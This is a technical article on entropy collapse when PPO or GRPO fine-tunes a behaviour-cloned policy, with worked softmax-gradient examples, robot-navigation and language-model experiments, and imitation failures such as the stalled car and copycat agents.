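# Entropy collapse in PPO fine-tuning and the amplification of habits learned by imitation

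## Imitation first, then PPO: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the results with a numerical reward and making the better-scoring actions more likely. A system that starts by acting at random may never earn a reward to learn from, so many developers first train a neural network to imitate recorded demonstrations, usually by people, and then apply reinforcement learning. For this second stage they often use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. Developers have used versions of this approach to train game-playing agents, simulated robots and language models.

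Reinforcement learning usually makes the system less random, and some of this is intended. But the system also finds better actions through randomness. If it loses that randomness early, which researchers call entropy collapse, training can settle on a habit learned from the demonstrations even though better actions were available.

### A robot trained twice

In *PIRLNav*, Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023) applied the recipe to a virtual robot that has to find an object, such as a bed, in an unfamiliar house. At each step the robot takes one of six actions: move forward 25 centimetres, turn left, turn right, tilt the camera up, tilt it down, or stop. An episode succeeds if the robot stops within a metre of the object, at a point where its camera could see the object, in at most 500 steps.

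Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, steered the robot through 77,000 demonstrations, which took about 2,378 hours. A network that copied them succeeded in 64.1% of validation episodes. The researchers then ran PPO with a reward only for success, which raised the success rate to 70.4%. PPO without the imitation stage made no progress, since nearly every random walk through a house ends with a reward of zero.

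### Policy, return and advantage

The *state* $s$ is the information available to the network when it chooses an action. For the robot, this is the camera image, its position, the name of the object and a memory of earlier steps. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of one).

The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the rule, here a network with weights $\theta$, that gives each action $a$ a probability in each state. The network's last layer puts out one number per action, a logit $z_a$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

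$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_a)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b)}$$

An action whose logit is 0.69 higher than another's is twice as probable. A softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can become so small that no realistic amount of training will sample the action again.

Imitation in its simplest form is *behaviour cloning*: supervised training to predict the demonstrator's action. The loss is the cross-entropy, summed over every step of the demonstrations:

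$$L_{BC}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

A step adds 0.51 to the loss if the policy assigned the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.6, and 2.30 if it assigned 0.1. If demonstrators in one state went forward 60% of the time, turned left 30% and turned right 10%, the loss is lowest when the policy has exactly those probabilities. Behaviour cloning thus copies how often demonstrators took each action, regardless of whether the action helped. (Ramrakhya and colleagues adjusted the loss slightly, giving more weight to steps at which the demonstrator switched to a new action.) Developers of language models call the same procedure supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

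We call the policy at the end of this stage the *cloned policy*, and its action probabilities at the start of reinforcement learning the *prior*. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) use a similar term in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, where they call a Minecraft agent trained on online videos a "behavioral prior".

Reinforcement learning trains the policy using the rewards that follow its actions. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, often with later rewards discounted. The value $V(s)$ is the average return when the policy acts from state $s$ onward, and the *advantage* of an action is how much better its return is than that average. If the robot succeeds 60% of the time from a certain doorway, but 75% of the time after turning left there, turning left has an advantage of +0.15. Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, make a sampled action more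 likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the update as the product of the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely and a number for how good the action was. An action that the policy never samples contributes nothing to the update.

### Policy entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. In one state it is

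$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 the sum is 0.307 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 0.898 nats. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is easier to picture.

| Probabilities of three actions | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of actions |
|---|---|---|
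| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 3.00 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.898 | 2.45 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.394 | 1.48 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.112 | 1.12 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

*Policy entropy* is the average of this quantity over states. For language models, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, average it over the tokens of each sampled answer and then over answers. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a comparison with the correct final answer, supplies the reward.)

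Entropy within a state differs from an *action share*, which is the fraction of all actions, across many states, that are of one kind. A robot that always goes forward in corridors and always turns at walls has zero policy entropy, even though its action shares are split between going forward and turning. Entropy also does not depend on which action has which probability, so swapping the probabilities of the best and worst actions leaves it unchanged.

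### The PPO objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO to get several updates out of each batch of experience. The current policy acts for a while, the algorithm estimates an advantage $\hat{A}_t$ for every action taken, and the weights then change over several passes through the same data. After that the algorithm collects a fresh batch. The danger is that repeated updates on old data push the policy too far. PPO guards against this with the ratio

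$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

of the action's probability now to its probability when the batch was new. The full objective, which training maximises, is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_t\big) - c_1\big(V_\theta(s_t)-V_t^{targ}\big)^2 + c_2 H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t))\Big]$$

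The first term is the clipped one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an action had probability 0.30 and a positive advantage, raising its probability increases the objective only until it reaches 0.36. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability helps only until it reaches 0.24. If an action with a positive advantage has mistakenly become less likely, the minimum selects the unclipped product, so the gradient still pushes its probability back up. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the update.

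Clipping limits the pace of change and leaves the total distance free. Each new batch resets the ratio to 1, so six rounds at the limit can carry an action from 0.30 to about 0.90. (Clipping also treats rare and common actions unequally, which matters later for the Qwen models.)

The squared error trains the value function, or critic, which predicts the return from each state and supplies the baseline for the advantages. Behaviour cloning trains only the policy, and an inaccurate critic produces inaccurate advantages. In a version of the robot experiment with 20,000 demonstrations, Ramrakhya and colleagues found that PPO raised success only from 52.0% to 53.6% when it started with an untrained critic. When they trained the critic first and phased in changes to the policy, success reached 61.9%.

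The last term is the optional *entropy bonus*, which raises the objective when the policy stays random. Schulman and colleagues set $c_2$ to 0.01 for Atari games and left the bonus out of the robot tasks. The idea is older than PPO. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recommends an entropy term for "discouraging premature convergence to suboptimal deterministic policies", which is a fair description of what is now called entropy collapse. The Atari experiments below examine how much the bonus helps a cloned policy.

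### KL divergence and GRPO

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution $p$ is from another, $q$:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Moving from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) gives a divergence of 0.42 nats, which measures only how much the policies differ, not whether the new one is better or worse. The order matters, since exchanging $p$ and $q$ gives 0.96 nats.

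 The 0.42 takes the new policy as $p$ and the old one as $q$.

Language-model training commonly penalizes the policy's KL divergence from a fixed reference policy, usually the cloned one, to discourage drift. This is called *KL anchoring*. Unlike clipping, it uses the same reference for every batch.

Much of the recent evidence on language models comes from a relative of PPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO drops the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

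$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$. If one answer in four is correct, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58. If all four are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt. The original version of GRPO also puts the KL penalty directly into the loss, whereas PPO for language models usually subtracts it from the reward. GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping, and it too reinforces whatever the current policy happens to sample. That is the main reason to expect the same problem with entropy. *DAPO* (2025), a report on large-scale training from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, records a rapid fall in entropy with plain versions of both algorithms. But GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, while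 PPO's critic allows advantages to differ between tokens, so the speed of a collapse under GRPO is weak evidence about its speed under PPO.

### Convergence and collapse

Entropy collapse is a fall in policy entropy early and deep enough that the policy stops trying actions it would need in order to improve. For example, suppose training moves a policy's probabilities over three actions from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, which lowers its entropy from 0.898 to 0.112 nats. The entropy curve is the same whichever action is best. If the first is best, the policy has converged. If the second is best, the policy has collapsed, because it now samples that action 1% of the time instead of 30% and has far fewer chances to discover that it is better.

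The damage tends to last. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that a deterministic policy never changes because it no longer produces evidence that other actions are better. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, Shen (2025) proved that for a softmax policy without an entropy bonus, the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy summed over the steps of an answer. Learning must therefore become very slow as entropy nears zero, whichever action the policy has come to favor.

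Examples of this drop in entropy are easy to find. Xu and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, and its entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. It attributes the drop to a feedback loop in which reinforcing successes concentrates the policy, the concentrated policy explores less, and the same successes recur. This explanation is plausible, but an entropy curve cannot show that better searches existed.

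Lower entropy sometimes helps. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) trained language models with no reward except their own confidence, and their accuracy rose on mathematics and science tests. Some of the largest gains came from models that had scored near zero because they followed instructions badly, so better reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained Qwen models of two sizes with GRPO and five variants of it, and found that the methods' ranking by accuracy did not match their ranking by entropy. One variant, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training, but the larger model still solved 71.0% of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 77.2% for the best variant. They ran each configuration once, so small gaps between methods mean little.

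Average token entropy falls partly because the model succeeds more often. The average includes both successful and failed answers, and Yu and colleagues found higher entropy in the failed ones. Suppose successful answers average 0.2 nats and failed ones 0.4. If the success rate rises from 30% to 80%, overall entropy falls from 0.34 to 0.24, even though neither kind of answer has become less varied.

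Performance can also break down while entropy is high. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) describes PPO agents that failed this way because the network gave the same nearly uniform distribution in every state.

*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a web-research agent with PPO-style clipping and advantages from group comparisons. It diagnoses collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy comes with a plateau in reward, then resumes training from an earlier checkpoint with a stronger entropy bonus. The plateau is a sensible warning sign, but reward also stops rising when a policy has found the best action. The way to distinguish the two cases is to test whether a more exploratory run from the same checkpoint reaches a higher reward.

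### The claim under study

The following sections examine whether fine-tuning with PPO or related algorithms tends to lower policy entropy, and whether the behaviour that survives depends on the cloned policy as well as the reward. If both are true, a habit that makes up a modest share of the cloned policy's actions can come to dominate without being the best choice.

The length of the imitation stage seems to affect how severely entropy collapses. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), entropy fell under GRPO from every starting checkpoint, and the collapse was more severe after more supervised fine-tuning.

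Ramrakhya and colleagues cloned three policies for the robot from different demonstrations: human searches, automatically generated exploration, and shortest paths to the object. They picked checkpoints with equal success, about 48%, on a subset of the training episodes, and fine-tuned each with PPO. Validation success was then 66.1% for the policy cloned from human demonstrations, 51.3% for exploration and 43.6% for shortest paths. The policies had different habits despite their equal success at the start, and PPO did not erase the difference. These success rates don't show which actions gained probability during fine-tuning, or why.

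## A three-action example: how a frequent action gains on a better one

One state with three actions shows how a cloned habit can grow while a better action stays rare. The habit, S (for shortcut), earns a reward of 0.5, and the cloned policy takes it 60% of the time. A better action, G, earns 1, but the policy takes it only 10% of the time because the demonstrators seldom did. The third action, O, earns nothing, and the policy takes it the remaining 30% of the time. Each episode lasts one step, so the return equals the reward. The average reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.4, so the advantages are +0.1 for S, +0.6 for G and −0.4 for O.

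### One gradient step

For a softmax policy, the derivative of $\log \pi(a)$ with respect to the logit $z_b$ is $1-\pi(b)$ if $b$ is the sampled action $a$, and $-\pi(b)$ if it is any other. A policy-gradient method multiplies this by the advantage and a step size $\eta$. One sample of action $a$ therefore changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_a = \eta A_a\,(1-\pi_a), \qquad \Delta z_b = -\eta A_a\,\pi_b \quad (b \neq a)$$

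The expected change in a logit is the average over all the actions that the policy might sample:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_b] = \eta\,\pi_b A_b - \eta\,\pi_b \sum_a \pi_a A_a = \eta\,\pi_b A_b$$

The sum is zero because advantages average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities. This leaves step size × probability × advantage. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state the same rule in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* for a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate adjustable logit for every action in every state.

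With a step size of 1, the example gives:

| Action | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Logit change | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.600 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.06 | 0.631 |
| G | 0.100 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.06 | 0.105 |
| O | 0.300 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.12 | 0.264 |

The update raises the logits of S and G by the same amount, 0.06, because G's advantage is six times as large but the policy samples S six times as often. Equal increases in the logits multiply both probabilities by the same factor, so S's probability rises by about 0.031 and G's by only 0.005.

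G does worse when it is rarer. If the cloned policy gave G 1% and O 39%, the push on S would be 0.114 and the push on G 0.007, and the ratio of S to G would also move in the shortcut's favour.

### Thirty steps with exact gradients

Repeating the calculation, with fresh advantages at every step, produces this path:

| Step | S | G | O | Average reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.40 | 0.898 |
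| 7 | 0.708 | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.50 | 0.806 |
| 18 | 0.456 | 0.469 | 0.075 | 0.70 | 0.908 |
| 30 | 0.096 | 0.880 | 0.024 | 0.93 | 0.428 |

The probability of the shortcut, S, rises for seven steps, mostly as the probability of O falls. By then the average reward has reached 0.5, the reward for S, so the advantage of S turns negative and its probability begins to fall. G overtakes S at step 18. Entropy falls, rises and falls again, and only the last fall reflects convergence on the best action.

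Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, simulated nearly the same situation, with two sampled actions per update and a step size of 0.1. At first, the probability of the frequent, moderately good action rose while that of the best action hardly changed. Later, the best action's probability began to rise and the frequent action's fell. The researchers argue that studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning narrows or widens a language model's abilities partly because some stop training during the early phase.

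Their argument favours longer training, but the training needed can be very long. Suppose O has disappeared and G has probability $g$. The average reward is then $0.5 + 0.5g$, and the pushes on G and S are $+0.5g(1-g)$ and $-0.5g(1-g)$. With a step size of 1, the gap between their logits closes by $g(1-g)$ per step, so G needs about 14 steps to reach one half from a probability of 0.1, about 110 from 0.01 and about 1,000 from 0.001. Each tenfold drop in G's starting probability requires roughly ten times as many updates, even with exact gradients.

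*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) describes this trap for policies that almost always choose a suboptimal action. The usual gradient estimate then has a tiny mean and variance, so even random errors seldom push the policy out. The delay can be far worse with many states. In *On the Effectiveness of Nonconvex Policy Optimization*, Chen (2021) cites a proof by Li, Wei, Chen and others that softmax policy gradients can take exponential time to converge.

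### What a finite batch misses

The exact gradient includes G at every step, however rare G is, but a training algorithm uses only the actions it samples. To first order, one sample of G in the starting state raises G's probability by 0.076, while one sample of S or O lowers it by 0.0024. The expected gain of 0.005 is the average of these rare large gains and frequent small losses.

Penalizing O also lowers G's probability. The penalty raises the logits of the other two actions in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.24 for S and 0.04 for G, and S's larger increase outweighs G's in the softmax. A batch without G therefore makes the shortcut more likely and both alternatives less likely.

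The chance of missing G depends on its probability and the number of samples. At a probability of 0.1, eight samples, the number Cui and colleagues used per prompt, miss G 43% of the time. If its probability has fallen to 0.01, a batch of 64 misses it 53% of the time. A 95% chance of sampling G at least once requires about 300 samples at a probability of 0.01 and about 3,000 at 0.001. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) identifies correct but unsampled tokens as the main bottleneck in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and notes that covering the rarest of them would take prohibitively many samples.

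Each batch that misses G also makes the next one slightly more likely to miss it. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this tendency "committal" behaviour and traces it to sampling from the policy being trained. Sampling from a separate policy that keeps every action reasonably likely would break this feedback loop, but that isn't simple for a language model because it has so many possible answers.

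Whether the policy eventually escapes depends on how fast it commits to an action. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) measures this as the rate at which an action's probability approaches 1 when the method samples only that action. Under plain softmax gradients with a constant positive reward, the total probability of the other actions shrinks roughly as $1/t$ after $t$ updates. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the policy will sample G sooner or later. If each update instead adds a fixed amount to the logit of S, the total probability of the other actions shrinks exponentially, so the expected number of future samples of G is finite and may be well below one.

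### When entropy falls

Policy entropy depends on which logits rise and on how probable those actions already were. Raising one logit $z_a$ slightly increases $\pi_a$ and takes probability from the other actions in proportion to what they have. Putting those changes into the definition of entropy gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\pi_a(\log \pi_a + H)$$

The bracket is positive when $\pi_a$ exceeds $e^{-H}$, which is one divided by the effective number of actions. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this value as a threshold: raising an action's logit lowers entropy if the action's probability is above it and increases entropy if the probability is below it. In the example, the threshold is 0.41, with S above it and both G and O below.

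An update changes every logit at once. The average of $\log \pi_a$ under the policy is $-H$, so adding up the separate effects produces minus a covariance:

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi_a(\log \pi_a + H)\,\Delta z_a = -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi_a,\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

Entropy falls when an update mainly raises the logits of actions that were already probable. Cui and colleagues adapted this result from Liu (2025), and *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives it using the same gradient with respect to the logits. Several remedies for entropy collapse use the covariance to choose which tokens to restrain.

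In the first step, raising S lowers entropy by 0.014, raising G increases it by 0.008, and lowering O reduces it by 0.011, for a total change of −0.017. Recomputing entropy from the new probabilities gives a change of −0.019, so the first-order formula is close even for a step this large.

The result changes under a different update rule. The *natural policy gradient* measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change, not by how much the logits do. For a tabular softmax policy, this removes the factor of probability from the update and leaves

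$$\Delta z_a = \eta A_a$$

G now gets a push of 0.6, S gets 0.1 and O gets −0.4. By the same covariance formula, S and O lower entropy by 0.023 and 0.037, but G raises it by 0.084, for a total of about +0.024 per unit of step size. A step of size 1 changes the probabilities of S, G and O to 0.634, 0.174 and 0.192 and raises entropy from 0.898 to 0.910. The two methods move entropy in opposite directions from the same policy and rewards. Cui and colleagues apply the natural-gradient version of the formula to PPO, arguing that PPO and the natural gradient both limit how far the policy moves. The analogy is reasonable, but PPO does not compute a natural gradient, so neither calculation can predict exactly what PPO would do here.

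They tested the plain version by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, leaving out PPO's clipped objective and counting each whole answer as one action. The covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves. Both were large early in training and then settled at a lower level, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was larger for easier prompts, where the model's more probable answers are more often correct. These results fit the theory but test it only loosely, because the formula is for single choices and the experiment treated a whole answer as one action, with its log-probability averaged over tokens.

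The derivation also assumes plain gradient steps. The optimizers developers normally use rescale the gradient for each weight, so real changes in entropy can differ from the formula's values.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of reward and penalty by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO while discarding either all tokens with negative advantages or all tokens with positive ones. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats without the negative tokens and at 0.884 without the positive ones, though average accuracy on mathematics tests was nearly the same, at 42.3% and 42.7%. They explain that a model usually samples tokens it already considers likely, so rewarding them concentrates the distribution and penalising them spreads it out. Penalties preserve variety only when they fall mostly on the common actions. In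 the three-action example, penalising O lowers entropy because O is below the threshold.

### How weights carry a habit between states

So far each state has had its own logits. A neural network computes the logits of every state from the same weights, so an update in one state also changes the logits of other states.

A small linear model shows the effect. Let two states have feature vectors $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, each of length 1, and let the logit of action $a$ be $w_a \cdot \phi(s)$. An update made in state 1 changes the logit of $a$ in state 2 by

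$$\Delta z_a(s_2) = \eta\,\pi_a(s_1)\,A_a(s_1)\;(\phi_1 \cdot \phi_2)$$

When the features have nothing in common, their dot product is zero and the habit does not change, but when they are similar, most of the update carries over to it.

Suppose a robot can go forward or turn, and the cloned policy goes forward 60% of the time everywhere. Going forward has an advantage of +0.1 in corridors, which make up 90% of the robot's experience, and −0.2 at doorways, which make up the other 10%. The overlap between the two states' features is 0.8. At doorways, the logit for going forward gains 0.9 × 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.043 from the corridors and loses 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.012 from the doorways. The logit for turning changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The robot therefore goes forward more often at doorways, where it should turn. With these numbers, any overlap above 0.22 has the same effect.

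The error need not be permanent. As the robot becomes certain of its action in corridors, the updates from corridors shrink, and the weaker updates from doorways can correct the error. This requires the network to distinguish corridors from doorways and the robot to still turn often enough to learn. If it has nearly stopped turning at doorways by then, the correction is slow for the reasons above.

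In a deep network, the dot product of features is replaced by a dot product of gradients over all the weights, and this product changes during training. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this makes the simple tabular formula much more complicated for transformers, the networks behind language models. There is some evidence that the effect spreads. When Jin and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, its entropy also fell on prompts from other subjects, though by less. This shows that greater certainty carries over between tasks, but not that any particular habit does.

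### Does repeated reinforcement push logits without limit?

Turner and Einhorn's forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* attributes mode collapse to the advantage itself. Their example has one state, the text "We had a", and two possible continuations, "wedding" with reward 1 and "party" with reward 0.5. The policy starts out equally likely to choose either. Its value estimate starts at zero and changes to the latest reward after each trial.

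The first "wedding" sampled has an advantage of 1, which raises its probability to 0.73. The value estimate is now 1, so "party" has an advantage of −0.5 and becomes less likely. The estimate then drops to 0.5, which gives the next "wedding" a positive advantage again. This cycle can repeat forever, and the probability of "wedding" approaches 1 even though "party" is still worth half as much.

Turner proposed comparing each reward with an estimate for the action taken, instead of an average over the policy's actions. Once the estimate for "wedding" reaches 1, choosing it again has no effect. In this simple setting, each action's logit rises by its reward and then stops, leaving "wedding" at about 62%.

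In the three-action example, the same rule multiplies each action's prior probability by $e$ to the power of its reward. Training stops with S at 0.634, G at 0.174 and O at 0.192, the same probabilities that one natural-gradient step of size 1 produced. The policy stays varied, but the shortcut remains its most likely action. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would bring G to 0.96, so the outcome depends on an arbitrary choice of reward scale.

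Einhorn tested the idea on a small transformer playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The best strategy was to alternate between cooperating and defecting, and PPO learned it almost immediately. With the modified advantage, the model alternated at first but then drifted towards more random play, and results varied between runs. PPO's loss of randomness was useful here because PPO had settled on the best strategy.

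Commenters objected that the oscillation comes from the value estimate's high learning rate, and that the real cause of collapse is poor exploration. One pointed out that some choices call for near-certainty. For example, a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for possibly injuring a colleague should not keep trying both. Turner maintained that a constant learning rate is enough to cause the problem in the example. He later wrote in a footnote that he had come to think reinforcement learning from human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse in language models, though he still considered the analysis correct under its assumptions.

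The objection about exploration is persuasive. In the exact calculation above, the value is always correct and the logit of G still rises without limit, as it should, because G is the best action. Unlimited growth becomes harmful when the policy has already stopped sampling a better action.

### The step-size experiments

Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, examined this with an agent that starts near the bottom of a square containing two goals. The nearby goal gives a reward of 1, the distant one gives 10, and each step subtracts 0.01. In one version, the agent can move in eight directions or stay still. In another, it can choose any direction and any distance up to a limit. The nearby goal resembles S because an exploring agent finds it more easily, although these agents were not first trained by imitation.

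The researchers drew 800 step sizes at random between $10^{-8}$ and $10^4$. For each, they trained agents with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that PPO builds on, and recorded how long the agents took to find a nearly optimal policy, up to a limit of 100,000 episodes. They repeated this with linear policies and neural networks, and with plain gradient steps and RMSprop, an optimizer that rescales those steps.

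Runs with step sizes below the best one were slower but usually succeeded. Just above the best step size, training times rose sharply and many runs failed, which is the "cliff" of the title.

The team tracked reward and entropy during training to check whether large steps fail simply because they overshoot and make the policy worse. Larger steps made entropy fall faster. Performance dropped suddenly in both successful and failed runs, but the failed runs then stayed on a low-entropy plateau. Some successful runs also lost entropy quickly, usually because the agent was already heading for the better goal, and a few escaped the worse goal late in training.

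Because the researchers chose the step sizes at random, the experiment gives good evidence that large steps cause both faster entropy loss and more failures. The evidence that low entropy causes the failures is less direct, since the researchers did not vary entropy separately in the REINFORCE runs.

They then repeated the two-goal experiment with PPO, with at least 500 runs for each of three entropy bonuses: none, 0.001 and 0.01. The cliff appeared again. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, PPO's actions also became less varied when the step size exceeded the best value. At the highest step sizes, the actions became more varied again while performance fell. The team interprets this as training breaking down altogether.

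Jordan and colleagues report several results that their account does not explain. Neural networks sometimes failed even with small steps, especially when the policy drew continuous actions from a single bell-shaped distribution. The researchers suggest that such a distribution may not be able to represent moves towards both goals, and that the networks may have lost some of their ability to change. For PPO with a neural network, final entropy fell as the step size grew, then rose, then dropped suddenly at the cliff, so step size alone does not determine how much randomness remains.

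Even if every update improved the policy, it could still settle on a worse action. In the three-action example, choosing S every time would raise the average reward from 0.4 to 0.5 but leave no further chance to find G. Natural gradients give rare actions a larger push, but Jordan and colleagues point out that the method needs an accurate estimate of the best action's value, which is hard to get when the policy seldom takes that action. In tasks with several steps, an action's value also depends on what the policy does next. Turning towards a distant room may be a poor move until a robot can search it well and the best move afterwards, so even an exact gradient can initially make the right action less likely.

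## What the demonstrations leave behind: shortcuts, missing actions and overtraining

In the three-action example, the cloned policy took the shortcut 60% of the time by assumption. Real policies pick up such habits during imitation, sometimes from demonstrations that contain no bad behaviour. They can also fail to learn actions that the demonstrator used, and too much imitation training can make a policy's answers so similar that reinforcement learning has little to compare.

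### The car that stays stopped

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained a network to drive in CARLA, a simulator with traffic lights, other cars and pedestrians. The network learned to reproduce an automated expert's controls from a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. The expert had access to the simulator's internal state and obeyed the traffic rules. But the network sometimes stopped the car, for example at a red light, and then failed to start it again.

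The researchers call this the inertia problem. A waiting car is stationary for many frames, and the expert applies no throttle in nearly all of them, so low speed predicts "no throttle" very well. If the expert waits for 200 frames and accelerates in the next one, a policy that predicts no throttle whenever the car is stationary is right 200 times out of 201. The training loss was the absolute error, which is lowest when the policy predicts the median, and the median throttle of a stationary car is zero.

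A policy that samples its actions would press the throttle in about 0.5% of stationary frames, whatever the colour of the light. Its entropy in those frames would be only 0.03 nats. Reinforcement learning would have the same difficulty as with the rare action G, because the policy would hardly ever try the correct action at a green light.

Codevilla and colleagues found that the share of inertia failures rose with the amount of training data. They counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle applied for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. Most of the best driving results came from 10 hours of demonstrations, not 50 or 100. Their explanation is that extra hours mostly repeat common situations, so variety grows too slowly.

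To fix this, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which pushes its visual layers to pick up cues such as free road ahead. In a new town with new weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck. Of two networks trained on identical data with different random seeds, one crashed more often while the other kept stopping when there was no danger.

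*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a more general account. Its example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, and it will predict the demonstrations very well. It fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. In the demonstrations, the consequence of an action may predict the action as well as its cause does, and behaviour cloning cannot distinguish the two.

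To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of agents for two control tasks and three Atari games. In Pong, the agents given the previous action predicted the expert's moves better on held-out demonstrations but scored lower when they played. The paper cites a similar result from a driving study by Wang and others. A network that saw the car's past positions predicted better than one that did not (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The loss that behaviour cloning minimises can therefore improve while the policy gets worse.

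To fix this, they train one network that can act with any subset of its inputs hidden. They then run it in the environment with different inputs hidden and use the rewards to work out which inputs to trust. Here reward does remove a cloned shortcut, because the search includes policies that ignore the misleading input, but PPO doesn't search over policies in this way.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that the misleading input is often the agent's own previous action. They call an agent that relies on it a copycat. The problem arises when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer the previous action from its observations, for example by comparing two camera frames.

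Researchers cloned experts for six simulated robots, giving each policy the current and the previous observation. They measured how well a separate network could predict each policy's next action from its last nine. The clones were more predictable than the experts on all six robots. On Humanoid, the mean squared error was 0.018 for the clone and 0.693 for the expert; on Half-Cheetah, 0.030 and 0.098. Some cloned Half-Cheetahs never began to move. Imitation alone had amplified the experts' tendency to repeat themselves, and the clones whose predictability increased most tended to earn the least reward.

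Wen and colleagues reduced the copying by training a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, while training the policy to prevent this. They also gave the second network the correct next action, so that training would not push the policy to discard information about the past that helps predict the next action.

### Shortcuts in newer robot policies

Many current robots use diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that these policies often make too little use of their past actions, the opposite of the copycat problem. Training policies with long histories to predict past actions as well as future ones tripled their performance across four real and six simulated tasks.

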